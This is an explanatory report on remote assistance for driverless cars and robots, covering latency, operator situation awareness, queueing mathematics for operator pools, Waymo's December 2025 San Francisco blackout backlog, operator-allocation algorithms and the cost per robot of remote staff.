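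Slowing down is the obvious way to compensate for delay. A car at 10 mph with a half-second delay travels as far before a correction takes effect as a car at 60 mph with a delay of less than a tenth of a second. Neumeier also developed a program that recommends a lower speed as latency rises. According to *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), the engineer Missy Cummings and her co-authors consider it unsafe to make a remote operator take over at high speed within seconds. They would limit takeovers to cars that are moving at less than 10 mph or have already pulled onto the shoulder. Tesla's speed limits for remote control are consistent with this view.

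### How long a person needs to grasp a scene

An operator who opens a request suddenly sees an unfamiliar street and has to build what researchers call *situation awareness*. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do next. Each level depends on the one below. An operator may see a pedestrian, realise that they are crossing the car's lane, and then judge whether the lane will be clear in time.

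Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people come to understand the traffic around a car. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, of a three-lane road seen from a moving car with four or six others around it. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their maps improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough.

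Other research, mostly on drivers sitting in the car, gives a similar range. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review that the British government published, puts the time at 3 to 20 seconds after a car asks its driver to take over. One simulator study that Lu and colleagues cite found that drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as if they had been driving all along.

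A remote operator may need longer still. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that awareness at a distance differs significantly from awareness in ordinary driving. According to a summary of their view by Royal Holloway (2021), the university where three of the four worked, operators probably need more time to take in a scene and may find it hard to feel present in the vehicle. Remote operators can't feel the car brake and may not hear an approaching siren.

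Remote drivers also depend on the quality of the video. Neumeier asked people to rate short clips of real driving at different levels of video compression. The 70 people with suitable screens judged at least one level good enough to drive by in eight of the ten scenes. In the other two, both in rain and poor light, they judged even the best version inadequate, so more bandwidth probably would not help in those conditions.

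Lu and colleagues' participants had a harder task than most operators. They had to remember a whole motorway scene in motion, while an operator usually looks at a stationary car's surroundings and answers one question. An operator can say which lane some cones close without knowing the speed of every car nearby. This may be why Waymo can report that its average exchange takes "a matter of seconds". But an operator who answers that fast often has not had time to understand the whole scene, and may not notice if the software asks about the wrong thing. Waymo judges its operators on both correctness and handling time, and the two can conflict.

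Operators also need time to enter their answer, and how much depends on the tool. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide up to four simulated cars at once through 600 metres of roadworks, with 120 seconds to finish. Participants either chose between paths that the software offered, placed points for the car to follow, or drew a path with the mouse. At the standard zoom, each car needed at least three inputs when choosing paths, seven when placing points and ten when drawing. Participants preferred choosing between paths, and they completed the fewest requests when drawing. They could handle several cars at once, but less well, and pilot tests showed that four were already very demanding.

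### Why advice can wait

In remote assistance, the robot's own software does the steering, so the operator's advice does not have to arrive at an exact moment. Advice such as "go round the left of the skip" still applies ten seconds later because the skip will still be there.

How much delay is acceptable therefore depends on how quickly the advice goes out of date. A closed lane may stay closed all day, a stopped lorry may leave within a minute, and a gap in traffic lasts a second or two. The onboard veto can catch some stale advice, and May Mobility's system also rejects expired commands.

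This reasoning is convincing, but few people have tested it. Colley and colleagues expect remote assistance to suffer less from delay than remote driving, but they deliberately left latency out of their experiment. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that specifies how much latency is dangerous for remote assistance. It also asks whether a slow connection gave the operator outdated information in the Austin school-bus case. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since the operator was in Michigan, where Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds. Faster networks would not fix wrong answers that arrive promptly.

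### What the robot does while it waits

A robot that sees a problem far enough ahead can ask for help before it has to stop. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, each car asked for help when it had 200 metres of planned path left, about the range of its sensors. A car travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) takes 45 seconds to cover 200 metres, which is long enough for an operator to look, think and reply. At the simulation's starting speed of 120 km/h it takes 6 seconds, less time than Lu and colleagues' participants needed to learn the layout of the traffic. So on a fast road, the vehicle generally has to deal with the problem itself first and get help later.

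Stopping is a good default for many robots. A delivery robot can usually wait safely on a pavement, and a warehouse robot can wait in an aisle. But a delivery robot that stops halfway over a pedestrian crossing is left standing in the road, and a robot arm may be holding something when it stops.

This problem is hardest for cars. Motional's cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly when they request help, and if the connection fails, they move to a safe position or stop "as appropriate for the roadway and surrounding conditions". Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a place to pull over. Markey's office points out that such plans assume the car can reach a safe place unaided, which it may not be able to do if it needed help because it could not determine where to go.

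During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked each other. Many were waiting for answers from operators who had too many requests. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* uses the incident to argue that the engineering definition of a safe stop should include a minimum standard. Smith had been pressing for one in J3016 for four years.

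Smith's argument is based on the standard's levels of automation. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition with no human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over on request. Since the definition allows a stop in the lane, a car can stop in traffic, wait for a remote operator, and still count as level 4. Smith would ask whether a human driver would have stopped there. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a real safe stop while it waits, it is level 4. If it "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The label matters because level 3 implies that the car's safety depends on somebody answering.

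A flexible definition, like Motional's, is defensible because the safest available stop depends on the road and on what has gone wrong. A car with a failed sensor or a burst tyre may do less harm by stopping where it is than by crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder, and a strict minimum could push it into the more dangerous manoeuvre. Also, according to J3016, its levels describe systems and do not prescribe how they should perform. On this view, rules about where cars may stop belong in regulation.

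Smith's comparison with a human driver answers much of this, because a person with a burst tyre might also stop in the lane. The objection is strong when a car cannot drive safely, but weak when it can drive and is waiting for permission, as seems to be true of many of the cars in San Francisco. For those cars, a minimum standard would probably also have to consider how long the car waits, since a driver who hesitates for five seconds at a dark traffic light is being careful, but one who stays for ten minutes is blocking the road.

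## How can requests reach a free worker quickly?

Many of the cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut were waiting for an operator to become free. Telephone companies had the same problem with callers waiting for switchboard staff more than a century ago, and the mathematics they used still applies. It explains why a robot company benefits from putting its operators into one pool, and why that pool can still fail when many requests arrive at once.

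### How long a request waits

The *load*, or average number of busy operators, is the *arrival rate* (the number of requests per minute) multiplied by the handling time in minutes. If a site receives 2 requests a minute and each takes one minute, the load is 2.

The site needs at least three operators. Two would be enough if a request arrived exactly every 30 seconds, but real requests come in clumps, and operators can't use their idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. With two operators, the queue would keep growing in the long run.

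In 1917 the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula for how often a caller has to wait. Engineers now call it *Erlang C*. For a load *a* and *c* operators:

- *A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!
- *B* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)
- chance of waiting = *B*/(*A* + *B*)

(The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6.) The terms of *A* are the relative likelihoods that 0, 1, 2 or more requests are in progress while somebody is still free. *B* is the relative likelihood that everybody is busy, however long the queue. For the site with three operators, *A* is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and *B* is 8/6 × 3 = 4, so the chance of waiting is 4 in 9, or 44 per cent.

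The mean wait is that chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by *c* − *a*, the average number of spare operators. Here it is 0.44 × 60 ÷ 1, or about 27 seconds, including requests answered at once. Requests that queue wait 60 seconds on average, and about one in six of all requests waits longer than a minute.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely, and that every robot waits until somebody answers. The last assumption is too pessimistic for Waymo, whose cars usually resolve their questions before the operator replies. The independence assumption is dangerous because it fails when many robots meet the same problem.

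### Why companies pool their operators

Suppose a company has five such sites, each with 2 requests a minute and three operators. At any moment, one site may have a queue while another has an idle operator. If all 15 operators share one queue, the mean wait falls from 27 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

| Arrangement, 10 requests a minute in all | Operators | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
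| Five separate sites with 3 operators each | 15 | 44% | 27 seconds |
| Five separate sites with 5 operators each | 25 | 6% | 1.2 seconds |
| One pool | 12 | 45% | 13 seconds |
| One pool | 15 | 10% | 1.2 seconds |

In the pool of 15, fewer than one request in a thousand waits longer than a minute. The separate sites would need ten more operators to match that.

Larger pools are more efficient still, because the number of spare operators needed for a given quality of service grows roughly with the square root of the load. A load of 10 needs about 5 spare operators, and a load of 100 needs about 16, only about three times as many.

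This is a strong reason for Waymo's use of one "work assignment pool" for every city. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that typical shifts overlap by an hour (5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m.). A small company can't pool to the same extent. May Mobility, for example, has "a relatively small number" of operators in one building.

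### When requests outrun the operators

The same pool falls behind once requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them. If demand doubles from 10 requests a minute to 20, the 15 operators can answer at most 15 a minute, so the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 robots are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an operator. If demand then falls back to 10 a minute, the operators need another half-hour to clear the backlog.

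A modest shortage of operators causes long waits because unanswered requests accumulate. When demand exceeds what the operators can handle by 33 per cent, a one-minute job waits ten minutes. To stop the queue growing, the company has to add more than five operators within minutes, but training one takes weeks.

Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its operators are in real time and, if needed, will transfer sessions to another centre, bring in more operators, or make fewer robotaxis available. A transfer works only if the other centre has spare capacity. Making fewer robotaxis available reduces the number of requests, so it works even when every operator is busy, though cars that have already stopped still need help.

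Operators could also take several requests at once, as in Colley and colleagues' experiment. But its participants were alert and rested, unlike an operator two hours into a surge.

### Matching a request to the right operator

A free operator may not be qualified to answer the request. Waymo's software sends a request only to an available person who holds the certificate for that type of request. Each operator's account gives access only to the tools that person has qualified to use. An operator who makes a mistake can lose the certificate at once and has to retrain before returning to live work.

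Certification makes sense because requests range from checking whether a car is clean to proposing a path around an obstacle, but it divides the pool. If the 15 operators in the example were split into five specialities of three people each, and nobody could cover for anyone else, the mean wait would go back up to 27 seconds. Companies can avoid most of this increase by giving people several certificates, so that an expert in difficult cases also answers easy questions when things are quiet.

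Waymo reserves the most complex and urgent work for its Event Response Team, whose members are all in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. The operators in the Philippines cannot join this team, so the pool for emergencies is much smaller than the total of 70 on duty.

Urgent requests also need priority. If one request in ten at the three-operator site is urgent and operators take those first when they become free, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 27 seconds to just under 10, while the wait for other requests rises from 27 seconds to 29. The benefit is much larger in a surge. In the overloaded pool with 20 requests a minute, urgent requests would wait about 5 seconds on average, while ordinary ones would wait minutes.

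It is hard to tell which requests are urgent. A robot's software can report that the robot has stopped in a traffic lane or been in a collision, but it may not detect that an ambulance is stuck behind the robot. Calls from police and firefighters therefore need to go near the front of the queue, regardless of how urgent the software rates the situation.

Requests sometimes have to move to another operator as well. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the software reassigns its work to the others, and an operator who logs out for a break leaves the pool immediately. Tesla has a second team in Palo Alto to back up the one in Austin. Each hand-over mid-request adds delay, because the new operator has to make sense of the scene from the beginning.

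### Choosing which robot to help

A simple queue serves the oldest request first, as the ARMADA system does. But many robots can continue without help, though more slowly or with more risk, so an operator may do more good by helping a robot that hasn't stopped yet. Researchers have tried several ways to choose automatically which robot to help.

Software can learn from operators which robot needs help most. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, assumed that a person can judge this when watching four robots but not when watching twelve. They recorded which of four robots an operator chose to control and used those choices to train a small neural network to score each robot. They assumed that the chance of choosing a robot is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so a choice is evidence that one robot needed help more than the others, but little evidence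 about whether the others needed it at all. The software then scored all twelve robots and switched the operator to the one with the highest score.

The trained scores picked the same robot as a simulated operator's true preferences 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a simpler model that treated every robot the operator had passed over as not needing help. Twelve people then guided robots through a video-game maze, and they did significantly better when the software chose the robot for them. In an earlier pilot test, the software only highlighted its suggestion, which confused people, and they preferred automatic switching. The method copies the operator's judgement, including any bad habits.

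Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, calculated the choice instead of learning it. They treated the fleet as a *restless bandit* problem, named after slot machines whose state keeps changing even when nobody plays them. In their model, each robot works through a series of tasks, may get stuck at any of them, and stays stuck until an operator helps.

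Finding the best allocation for the whole fleet quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. One approach instead gives each robot a number called the *Whittle index*. If the company paid a fee for every moment of help, a robot in serious trouble would be worth helping even at a high fee, while one doing well would be worth helping only if the fee were close to zero. A robot's index is the fee at which helping it and not helping it are equally good. If three operators are free, they help the three robots with the highest indices.

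In simulated cases small enough for the researchers to compute it, the index rule cost at most 13 per cent more than the best possible policy. With nine robots and three operators, the rule took about two millionths of a second to choose, against 62 seconds for a method that looked two steps ahead. The company needs to know how likely each robot is to fail at each task, with and without help, which it could estimate from its records. Like Erlang's formula, the model assumes that robots get into trouble independently.

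Planning the help in advance is harder. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) studied how one operator, who can speed up any task by taking control, should choose tasks so that the last robot finishes as early as possible. They proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

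The proof turns a famous logic puzzle into a scheduling problem. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "X or Y or not Z", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each clause becomes a robot that meets its deadline only if the operator helps it at least once. The chances to help for "X" and "not X" overlap in time, so the operator can take only one. A schedule in which every robot meets its deadline therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and a fast scheduling method would also solve the puzzle quickly.

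Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, but a quick method can come close to it. An exact solver took about 296 seconds for three robots with 15 tasks each, which is too slow for live use. The quick method repeatedly adds the most useful intervention and then removes gaps in the operator's schedule. It came within 5 per cent of the best schedule in over 90 per cent of small cases. Robots without any help took about 21 per cent longer than the best schedule, so the quick method captured most of the benefit. The exact times of all the tasks must be known in advance, which may be realistic in a warehouse but is not on a street.

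Newer methods are meant to keep requests from piling up. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans a fleet's routes so that no more than a fixed number of vehicles need a remote controller in any time interval. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator's attention.

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) studied the timing of requests to on-site staff by simulating two delivery robots on 33,079 real hospital transport requests. Staff had to load, receive and sometimes clean the robots. A dispatcher that forecast this work and tried to minimise lateness still began 46 per cent of robot missions when no porter was free. Letting a robot leave only when idle staff could serve it halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because robots went out less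 often. A more exact scheduler did not choose missions any better than the forecast. Porters working without robots were the least late, but they had time to spare in this hospital.

The same rule might suit a robot company with remote operators. When all the operators are busy, the company could hold back new trips that are likely to need help. For a taxi company, that means turning away customers, so it has a reason to wait too long.

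### Paying people to stand by

The open-pool model can also handle a surge by recruiting more people at once. Ordinary online crowd work is too slow for this, because a worker first has to notice the task and accept it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at MIT reduced the delay in *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011) with the *retainer model*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about half a cent a minute to stay on call. The workers could do other things while they waited, and an alert called them back when a task arrived. If they had been on call for less than ten minutes, about half responded within two seconds and about three-quarters within three.

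In a 2012 paper, *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, Bernstein and colleagues used queueing theory to work out how many people to keep on call. Each task takes one person out of the reserve, and the system immediately starts recruiting a replacement. If *r* is the average number of tasks that arrive while it recruits one replacement, and *c* is the size of the reserve, the chance that a task finds nobody on call is

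(*r*ᶜ/*c*!) ÷ (1 + *r* + *r*²/2! + … + *r*ᶜ/*c*!)

At the earlier site, which receives 2 requests a minute, *r* is 2 if recruiting a replacement takes a minute. A reserve of six people would then be empty for about 1.2 per cent of requests. Keeping all six on call at half a cent a minute each costs at most $1.80 an hour, plus payment for the work itself. If demand doubles and recruitment stays as fast, the reserve is empty for about 12 per cent of requests, and those requests wait about a minute for a new recruit. The backlog does not keep growing as it would with a fixed staff.

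The 2012 paper also tested calling workers back shortly before a task arrived. Workers then started the task about half a second after it was posted, so most of the wait would come from the signal delay and the time needed to understand the scene.

These results show that a company can assemble a crowd within seconds, but the price is for simple online tasks in 2011. Workers who can take responsibility for a car or handle a customer's belongings would cost more, and the company would have to train and vet them before a surge in requests. There would also be fewer certified workers than people in a general crowd, and if a storm stopped several companies' robots, those companies might all try to recruit the same people.

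A crowd can also give an answer before the robot needs it. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes *look-ahead assistance*, a method that Lundgard and colleagues developed. When a vehicle approaches something uncertain, software simulates many versions of what could happen next and sends each one to a different person. The vehicle then uses the answer for the version that fits what actually happens. Several people can judge the same version to make the answer more reliable. This could give a robot human judgement faster than any person can react, but each call for help occupies dozens or hundreds of people.

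Daw and colleagues calculated how many operators a remote help service needs. They estimated the number of calls from 2018 reports of how often test cars in California had handed control back to a person, assumed that each answer takes a minute, and allowed at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that every operator would be busy. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would need at most 1,000 operators even if each call produced 500 questions. For all the cars in a city, the number of operators grew more slowly than traffic. Total miles driven in Los Angeles are about 2.1 times those in Minneapolis, but Los Angeles needed only 1.8 times as many operators.

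The absolute numbers from Daw and colleagues are far too optimistic for a present-day fleet. They used a rate of one call per 11,154 miles for whole cities, and at that rate Waymo's 4 million miles a week would produce about two calls an hour. Waymo keeps 70 people on duty, far more than that would require. Handing control to a person in a test car is evidently much rarer than asking a remote operator a question.

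Questions that arrive in batches require more staff than the same number spread out. Suppose 10 one-minute questions arrive each minute. If they come singly, the number in progress has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they come ten at a time, it is about 7.4, so the pool needs roughly 12 spare operators instead of 5. Doubling the number of calls requires less than twice the staff, but doubling the number of questions per call requires exactly twice the staff. Daw and colleagues warn that a manager who treats batches as merely a higher arrival rate will always have too few staff.

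Real robots can also send requests in batches if they share a street, a city or a software version, because a single event can make hundreds of them ask for help in the same few minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. Operators fell behind, and cars sat in the street waiting for replies.

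KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing the following March, says that over 1,500 cars stopped for two minutes or more. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that police or firefighters moved. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

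Meanwhile, one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for first responders. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on this line, which suggests that the same people handled both. Anyone stuck behind a stalled car had no quicker way to get it moved. A staff shortage is a weak excuse for the delay, because even a badly overloaded pool could have answered these calls after a short wait if it had given them priority.

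Waymo suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. This stopped new requests, but only after many cars were already stuck.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long each took, so outsiders can't reconstruct the queue. A hypothetical example shows how easily one could form. If 70 operators were on duty, as in February 2026, and each confirmation took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 300 cars each met a dark signal every two minutes and asked for help every time, they would send 150 requests a minute. Stopped cars would then block others, which might also need help. Operators would also answer fewer requests a minute, because finding a way out of a jam would take longer than confirming that a junction is clear.

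Pooling could not prevent this. A national pool can absorb an ordinary local rush because one city is usually quiet while another is busy. But the blackout was large enough to affect the whole pool, and during an event that large, cars in other cities may have to wait too. The calculation that favors 15 shared operators is valid only when the robots' problems are unrelated.

At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference that night. Jain is probably right, because an extra tenth of a second of signal delay is negligible compared with a wait of several minutes. The number of operators matters more. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of remote help, but the backlog shows that supply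 did not increase fast enough. Waymo would not say how many operators it has per car or when it would have more capacity.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it had coped with smaller outages. Its most important change after the blackout was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should help more than hiring would, because cars that send fewer requests spend less time waiting for answers. But the requests that Waymo removes were also safety checks, and some may have caught mistakes.

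According to KQED, Waymo also revised how its staff respond to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents, though it gave no numbers. SFCTA adds that the company gave its emergency phone staff more training and set up a kind of triage for operational problems. City officials also asked Waymo to feed the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars' software, but its representative could not commit to that at the hearing. The request seems sensible, because a car that stays away from a fire doesn't need an operator's help to get past it.

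Police and firefighters are still the last resort. Fire department officials told the hearing that they cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even when they answer. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on the limits of safe stops, found the same pattern in many of the incidents it reviewed, and argues that better remote assistance and remote control could relieve first responders. That would require enough operators to handle a surge.

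### Later stoppages

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt. Mayor Daniel Lurie raised the matter with the state (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

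The reported causes were congestion and flat batteries, and a shortage of operators was not among them. An operator can't drive a car through a solid traffic jam or recharge its battery, so having more operators might not have helped much. Sending fewer cars to the park would have helped more, and the date and place of the fireworks were known in advance.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area, and several Waymo cars that could not get through caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The company acted earlier than it had in the blackout. It followed the storm's approach, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still ended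 up disabled or blocking traffic at flooded junctions. That was far fewer than in the blackout, but the storm was also an easier test because the company could see it coming.

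## What does remote help cost?

A company pays its operators by the hour, whether or not any robot requests help. The cost of remote help per robot therefore depends mainly on how many robots share each operator.

### How many robots one person can help

The standard formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. It uses two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, most of which usually goes on thinking. The formula is:

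robots per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, each 21-minute cycle uses one minute of the operator's time, so 21 such robots would keep the operator fully busy. The "+ 1" counts the robot being helped while the other 20 work.

A manager could raise this number just by slowing the robots down. A slower robot takes longer to reach its next problem, so its neglect time rises, but it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that the two times are not independent. An operator with more robots has more to remember about each, so every interaction takes longer.

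The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting:

robots per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request in the example waits one minute, the answer falls from 21 robots to 20 ÷ 2 + 1, or 11.

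Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with people who supervised four simulated military aircraft, rerouting them when plans went wrong and approving weapons release. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent. Aircraft waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent when the software was highly automated and people handled only the exceptions.

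The corrected formula counts a robot's waiting time as operator time. That seems right when the operator is looking at the wrong robot, but it overcounts when the operator is busy helping another one, because that time was not wasted. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can handle under human constraints, not as a prediction. Remote help for driverless taxis also avoids much of the problem they found, because the car calls the operator.

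If people have to judge when to check on a robot, their trust in it affects how many robots they can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. The wider the gap, the further the person falls short of the number of robots that the robots' actual abilities would allow. In its experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

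### From a ratio to a cost per hour

None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey disclosed what it pays its operators. The table assumes $30 for each hour an operator is on duty, including payroll taxes and benefits. Every figure changes in proportion to this rate.

| Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | |
| 3 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
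| 20 | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| 40 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

The savings shrink because the cost per robot is the operator's wage divided by the number of robots. For a robot that runs 14 hours a day, going from 3 robots per operator to 20 saves about $43,000 a year, while going from 20 to 40 saves about $3,800. At 20 robots per operator, the remaining cost is $1.50 an hour per robot. That is the most a company could still save on operators, so it may gain more from a cheaper robot or a few more deliveries a day.

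### Why a busy operator is a slow one

If a company gives its operators so many robots that they never sit idle, the robots wait longer for help, and a waiting robot costs money too. The next table applies the queueing mathematics of the previous section to one operator whose robots each work alone for 20 minutes on average and then need a minute of help, with both times varying at random. The assumed cost of owning and running a robot is $2 an hour for a small delivery robot and $10 an hour for a robotaxi. The last two columns add the operator's $30 to the robots' cost and divide the total by the hours that the robots actually work.

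| Robots | Operator busy | Mean wait | Cost per working hour, delivery robot | Cost per working hour, robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 51% | 46 seconds | $5.14 | $13.85 |
| 16 | 71% | 1 minute 36 seconds | $4.38 | $13.42 |
| 21 | 87% | 3 minutes 11 seconds | $4.14 | $13.82 |

With 21 robots, the number that the simple formula recommends, between three and four are standing still at any moment. That is tolerable for cheap delivery robots, and their cost per working hour is still falling at that number. For robotaxis, the cheapest of the three arrangements is 16 cars, which leaves the operator idle for more than a quarter of the shift. The calculation leaves out passengers who give up on the service and traffic stuck behind a stopped car, both of which favour giving the operator even more idle time.

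People also get worse at the job when they are too busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, an operator also reaches that limit at about 16 robots.

A large company can partly avoid the conflict by pooling its operators. If ten operators shared 160 of these robots, each would be just as busy as the operator with 16, but the mean wait would be under ten seconds. So the number of robots per operator that works for a fleet of thousands can be too risky for a fleet of twenty.

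### What the ratio leaves out

Somebody has to be on duty even when few robots are running. Aurora's trucks drive day and night, and Interiano describes operators who work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three. That averages 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four people to staff one desk for all 168 hours of the week, not counting cover for illness and holidays. At $30 an hour, the desk costs $720 a day. That is $3.60 per robot for a fleet of 200, but a startup with 10 robots pays $72 per robot, even if one person could easily look after 20.

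May Mobility seems to have no night shifts, since the shifts in its letter all fall between 7:45 in the morning and 6 in the evening. But its operators get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. They are active for 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes, so covering the short breaks adds about 12 per cent to the cost of staffing a desk for an hour.

Training is expensive if people leave quickly. Motional trains its operators for about 60 days. At 40 hours a week and $30 an hour, that is roughly $10,000 in pay before a trainee answers requests alone. Spread over two years of work, this adds about $2.50 an hour, compared with about $10 over six months.

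Supervisors also add to the cost. Waymo's team leads coach each operator monthly, and Tesla's audit a selection of sessions every week. If one supervisor at $45 an hour looks after ten operators, supervision adds $4.50 to each operator-hour. Together with breaks and two years' worth of training, this raises the cost of a $30 operator to about $41 an hour. With 20 robots per operator, the hourly cost per robot rises from $1.50 to about $2.

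Field crews may cost more than remote help itself. A remote operator cannot change a tyre, clean a seat or tow a car, so a company also needs people near the robots. At the same wage, one roadside worker for every 20 cars costs as much as one remote operator for every 20 cars. Better remote help can reduce call-outs, which may save more than assigning more cars to each operator. Network charges are harder to generalise about, but a robot that streams video all day will use far more data than one that sends video only when it requests help.

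### What real fleets achieve

Companies rarely define "robots per operator" in the same way, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Fleet | Date | Robots per operator | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis, United States | 2023 | 15 to 20 | Company statement |
| Pony.ai robotaxis, China | 2025 | Up to 20, with a target of 30 | Company statements to investors |
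| Waymo robotaxis, United States | February 2026 | About 43 | Cars in the fleet divided by operators on duty |
| Baemin delivery robots, Seoul | December 2026 | More than 20 | Company statement |

The number of cars per remote assistant can leave out much of the labour a fleet needs, as it did at Cruise, which General Motors stopped funding in 2024. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, one person could then look after 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, a much lower ratio, which makes sense if requests come in clumps. But *The New York Times* reported the same month that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, counting everyone who supported the fleet. At that level, a robotaxi may not need less labour than a taxi with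 a driver, although Cruise was still small and was probably staffing for growth.

Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant could look after up to 20 cars. According to Quartr's *Pony AI (PONY) Q2 2025 earnings summary*, the company was confident it would reach its target of 30 by the end of that year.

A more recent article, *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (刘, 2026), compares two robotaxi companies' third-quarter results and reports that Pony.ai now makes a profit on each car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The company had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September. Its calculation covers seven costs: depreciation, charging, pay for remote assistants and ground crews, cleaning and maintenance, insurance, parking, and network charges. Depreciation is about half of the total. Remote assistants' pay is only part of one of the other six costs, so doubling the number of cars per assistant would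 change the total only slightly. WeRide also reports positive unit economics in Guangzhou. Neither company is profitable as a whole by its usual adjusted measure, and both spent more on research in the quarter than they earned in revenue.

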